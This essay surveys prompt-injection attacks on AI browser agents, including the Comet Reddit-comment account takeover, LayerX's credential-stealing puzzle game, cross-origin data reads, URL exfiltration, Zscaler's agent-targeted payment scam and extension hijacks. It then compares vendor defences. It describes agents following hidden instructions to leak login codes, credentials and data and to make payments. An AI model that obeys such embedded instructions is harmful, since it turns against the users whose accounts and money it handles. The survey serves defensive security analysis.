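*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) described an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Chaikin and Sahib found it while working for Brave, a rival browser company. In the attack, a user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. Comet followed the instructions and looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in their Gmail, and posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

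Only the instruction was hidden, since the agent used ordinary pages and anyone on Reddit could read its reply. If Comet showed pages as it opened them, a user who had asked for a summary had good reason to be alarmed when their email appeared.

The user would also have had about 40 seconds to stop Comet before it posted the code, if Comet worked at the same speed as Xu's desktop agent. The attack needed at least six actions after the user's request, and Xu's agent took an average of 6.5 seconds between looking at the screen and acting. That is plenty of time for someone who is watching, but people often ask for a summary so that they can do something else.

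Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. A later one seemed to work, but Chaikin and Sahib found after publication that it hadn't fully solved the problem either.

The security company LayerX used a puzzle game on a web page to test six tools, Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude in Chrome. The game rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Its last step sent the agent to copy login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in. All six tools copied the credentials and gave them to the attacker. Mascellino (2026) reported the results in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The results became public in June 2026, but LayerX had notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the tests covered older versions of the tools.

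In this case even the instruction was on the screen. A user who was watching might have recognised their own repository, but they had asked the agent to win a game, and an unfamiliar page is less surprising in a game than during a summary. LayerX argues that asking the user a question such as whether to copy data from their GitHub repository would have stopped the attack. The question would at least have been about GitHub instead of the game, but people approve most requests of this kind.

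In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the AI browser Comet obeyed faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice, when a user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it. They also reported that another AI browser, Fellou, partly resisted hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones, even if the user only asked it to open the page. A filter that removed hidden text might have caught the blue text if it checked contrast, but it would have left the text that Fellou obeyed.

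### Actions with no visible surface

Much of what an agent does never appears on a page. Browsers have always worked partly out of sight, but the same-origin policy limits the damage a site can do by preventing its scripts from reading or changing another site's pages, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the user's bank balance in another. An agent may have access to both tabs, and it can carry information from one to the other.

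#### Reading another site's data

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tried seven AI browsers on a set of test pages in January and February 2026. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

| AI browser | Read hidden elements | Read another site's frame | Read masked passwords | Typed into the page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes, if logged in | yes |
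| Claude in Chrome | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | yes | no | no | only after switching to Agent Mode |
| Gemini in Chrome | no | yes | no | yes |
| Comet | no | yes | no | yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |

All seven also read parts of the page that were off screen. The table records only what the agents did, which may be less than they were capable of, because a model may decline an action that its software allows.

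A password box shows dots so that people looking at the screen can't read the password. Atlas and Claude read it anyway, without changing anything the user can see.

The harm comes when the agent passes on the data it has read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this with Atlas in Agent Mode, which copied content from another site's frame and leaked it to the malicious page containing that frame. The attack also worked in the other direction, so a malicious advertisement could steal from the page that displayed it. In the version they describe in most detail, the agent types the stolen content into a form that submits automatically, so the user might see the text appear but too late to stop the leak. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access this attack needs, but the researchers' simple injections didn't work on them.

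#### Background tabs and memory

Copilot didn't read frames, but it read other open tabs without asking. Brave Leo, Gemini and Claude read other tabs only with the user's permission. A user who gives permission still sees only one tab at a time, so they can't watch what the agent reads in the others.

Some agents also remember pages from earlier conversations. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that a fictional Alice had mentioned liking on different pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that an agent could remember a false phone number from a phishing page in the same way, and supply it later when the user asks how to call their bank. The user would then have no suspicious page in front of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't carry out this attack on a real bank's details, but they did see Atlas mix up which page a fact had come from.

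#### Network requests

Opening a web page can itself leak data, because the browser sends the page's address to a server and the address can contain information. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes such leaks in several AI browsers. The security company didn't name the browsers because their vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

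In one test, a malicious document led the agent to fetch the user's name from a site where they were logged in. The agent's request included the user's login cookies, so the site treated it as the user's own. The agent then sent the name out as part of a web address. Restricting the agent to approved sites didn't reliably prevent such leaks, because search queries and failed attempts to find a site can also carry data. In another test, the agent inferred the user's city from personalised search results and sent it out.

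The agent's reply may not reveal any of this. Trail of Bits wrote one document so that an agent asked to summarise it would say it was about butterflies.

In another demonstration, the harm began only after the agent had finished. A malicious page got the agent to open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account to be their own. The site would be genuine and the boxes they typed into would be visible, and the only clue might be the name on the account.

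#### Direct tool calls

An agent can also act through a tool that has no page. *open sesame* describes a November 2025 disclosure that an interface in Comet gave access to the user's computer without explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface after the disclosure. A user watching the browser window would have seen no button or form, and a rule limiting the agent to visible controls would have had no control to check.

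### Live sites that target agents

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two campaigns on live websites. The first used a page posing as software documentation. It contained off-screen instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The page offered human visitors the same purchase, so they could see the demand for money but not the instructions written for agents.

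Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had a browsing tool and a payment tool. The agent had no spending limit, and no real money was involved. Four of the models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A rule about which buttons the agent may press wouldn't have prevented the payments, because the agent had a separate tool for them.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the small amount the site requested, so they probably came from something else. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker might have set the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. A small charge would also be easy to miss on a card statement.

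The second campaign imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to try to persuade agents that the fake was official. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test setup and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

The immediate effect here is just a wrong answer. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who had a similar worry that an attacker might only want to bias an agent's opinion while it shops. The user sees the recommendation, but nothing on the screen shows that someone has tampered with it.

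### Malicious browser extensions

In the cases so far, the attacker controlled some content that the agent read. A browser extension can also interfere with the assistant itself. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes demonstrations of this by the company Forever Security on those four browsers and on Claude in Chrome.

In all five products, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from a trusted page on the vendor's website. The extension altered that page and sent its own commands through it. It could direct the agent in every product except Chrome. It could read files on the computer through Chrome and Comet, and through Chrome it could also switch on the camera and microphone. Trent (2026) adds in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the researchers made an agent summarise a user's emails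 and send them out.

The instructions don't have to appear on any page the user has open, and the agent can read a file without changing what is on the screen. Keeping the agent's controls in a panel that ordinary websites can't access, as suggested earlier for the Approve button, doesn't help if an extension can alter the page that the panel takes instructions from.

Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The other three findings rest on Forever Security's own account. All five attacks require the victim to have already installed the malicious extension, which is plausible. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes malicious Chrome and Edge extensions that affected real users. Those extensions stole saved logins directly, without needing an AI assistant.

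Extensions can also falsify what the user sees. In May 2026, LayerX disclosed that Claude in Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, without checking whether it came from Anthropic. *open sesame* describes a demonstration in which an extension with no special permissions had Claude find a private file in Google Drive and share it with an outsider. According to IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026), an attacker could also manipulate the assistant's interface and erase the evidence.

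Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes an extension that draws a fake assistant next to the page. It passes most questions to a real model and shows the model's answers, but can change them on chosen topics. A user who watches the sidebar closely is in much the same position as the Bybit signers, who carefully reviewed a false display.

### The cases compared

The last two columns of this table are inferences from the published accounts, which don't report any tests of a rule limiting agents to visible actions or of a user trying to intervene. Only the two Zscaler cases come from live sites.

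| Case | Was the instruction hidden? | Was the control hidden? | Was the effect hidden? | Would a visible-only rule have stopped it? | Would a watching user have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet and the Reddit comment | yes | no | no, until the account takeover | no | possibly, within about 40 seconds |
| Comet's screenshot and Fellou's page | nearly, in Comet; no, in Fellou | depends on the instruction | depends on the instruction | no | depends on the instruction |
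| Login to the attacker's account | not necessarily | no, the agent opened a link | yes | no | unlikely |
| Data sent out in a web address | not necessarily | no, the agent made a request | yes | no | unlikely |
| Atlas copying from another site's frame | not necessarily | not necessarily | briefly visible | only if the form was hidden | probably too late |
| Six tools and the puzzle game | no | no | no | no | possibly |
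| Payment for a false licence | yes | no, the agent had a payment tool | yes, until the statement arrives | no | only if the tool asked first |
| False DeBank site | yes | no, the agent gave an answer | yes | no | unlikely |
| Malicious extensions | yes | not necessarily | often | no | unlikely |

The visible-only rule does badly against these attacks because none of them needed a hidden control. Removing hidden text before the model reads the page would have helped more, because it would have dealt with the Reddit comment and much of the text on Zscaler's two sites.

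Published incidents are a biased sample. Security researchers look for stolen accounts and passwords, which make a convincing report. When an agent enters a phone number in a newsletter form's hidden box, the user notices nothing, except perhaps a marketing call a month later that they can't trace to the form. The evidence for that problem comes from experiments such as the Ghost Field study, and the lack of published incidents is only weak evidence of how often it happens.

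A watching user had a reasonable chance of stopping the attack in only two of the cases. In both, the agent had to open a page the user would recognise before it could do any damage. But the researchers weren't trying to avoid being noticed, and an attacker who expected the user to be watching could use a less visible method, such as a web request.

### What vendors added

OpenAI gave its agents a watch mode, in which the agent pauses on sensitive sites such as email if the user switches away from its tab. It also gave them a takeover feature, in which the user controls the browser while typing a password or card number and the agent doesn't see what they type.

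Watch mode would have helped against an attack like the one on Comet, because the agent couldn't have read the login code in Gmail while the user was in another tab. But watch mode can't detect whether the user is paying attention to the tab, and it doesn't make network requests visible. Takeover protects secrets that the user types, but not those already stored in an account, such as the credentials in LayerX's game.

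Atlas had a third protection that depended less on users' attention. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch Agent Mode into a "logged in" state before it would use their accounts. An attacker can steal far less through an agent without logins, but the agent also can't do anything in the user's accounts. Once the researchers had turned the setting on, it stayed on. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* credits OpenAI with adopting several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. Of the six vendors, LayerX listed only OpenAI as having fixed the puzzle flaw. These protections matter less now that OpenAI has shut Atlas down.

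Google's site limits for its Chrome agent apply whether or not anyone sees what the agent does. If the list of permitted sites is right, an agent summarising a Reddit post can't open Gmail. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant to a task, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. The limits also can't stop an attack that stays on one site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious Instagram message that led an agent to collect the user's contacts or other messages, which the agent could then leak through Instagram's own chat.

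Chrome's separate check of proposed actions could catch some of these cases, since sending contact names to a stranger doesn't fit a request for a summary. The puzzle game would be harder to judge, because the user had asked the agent to follow the game.

Anthropic lets users choose which sites Claude in Chrome may work on, and it blocks some sensitive categories, such as banking, altogether. The block works even if the user isn't paying attention. Site permissions protect less against an attack on a site the user has already allowed, which for a programmer would probably include GitHub. LayerX reports that Anthropic's patch for the puzzle flaw failed.

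There is little evidence of how much any of these measures helps. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that agents often stopped their simple injections by asking the user to confirm, which is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's near-zero attack success rates for its newer models measure how well the models resist injections, not how much protection the site permissions add.

In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks that made five AI browsers act against their users, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. The browsers were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The attacks used an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim never had to click on anything. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* adds that approval prompts didn't reliably stop every attack. Zenity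 began reporting the flaws to vendors in late 2025, so some may predate the current protections.

### Isolating the agent

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file that had entered the conversation, and use it to decide where the agent could send requests:

- If the list is empty, the agent can contact any site.
- If it contains one site, the agent can contact only that site.
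- If it contains two or more sites or files, the agent can't contact any site, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

Limiting an agent to a single source would have stopped the attack on Comet, since an agent that had read a Reddit page couldn't then have opened Gmail. But it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops. The agent could sign the user up for the newsletter if it had read only the newsletter's page, but not if it had also opened a PDF of the user's details.

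As a simpler short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins or history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also want browsers to keep agents for different sites apart, and they advise people to avoid AI browsers for now. A newsletter sign-up would work in a separate browser because it doesn't need a login, but the agent could still type a phone number from the chat into the hidden box.
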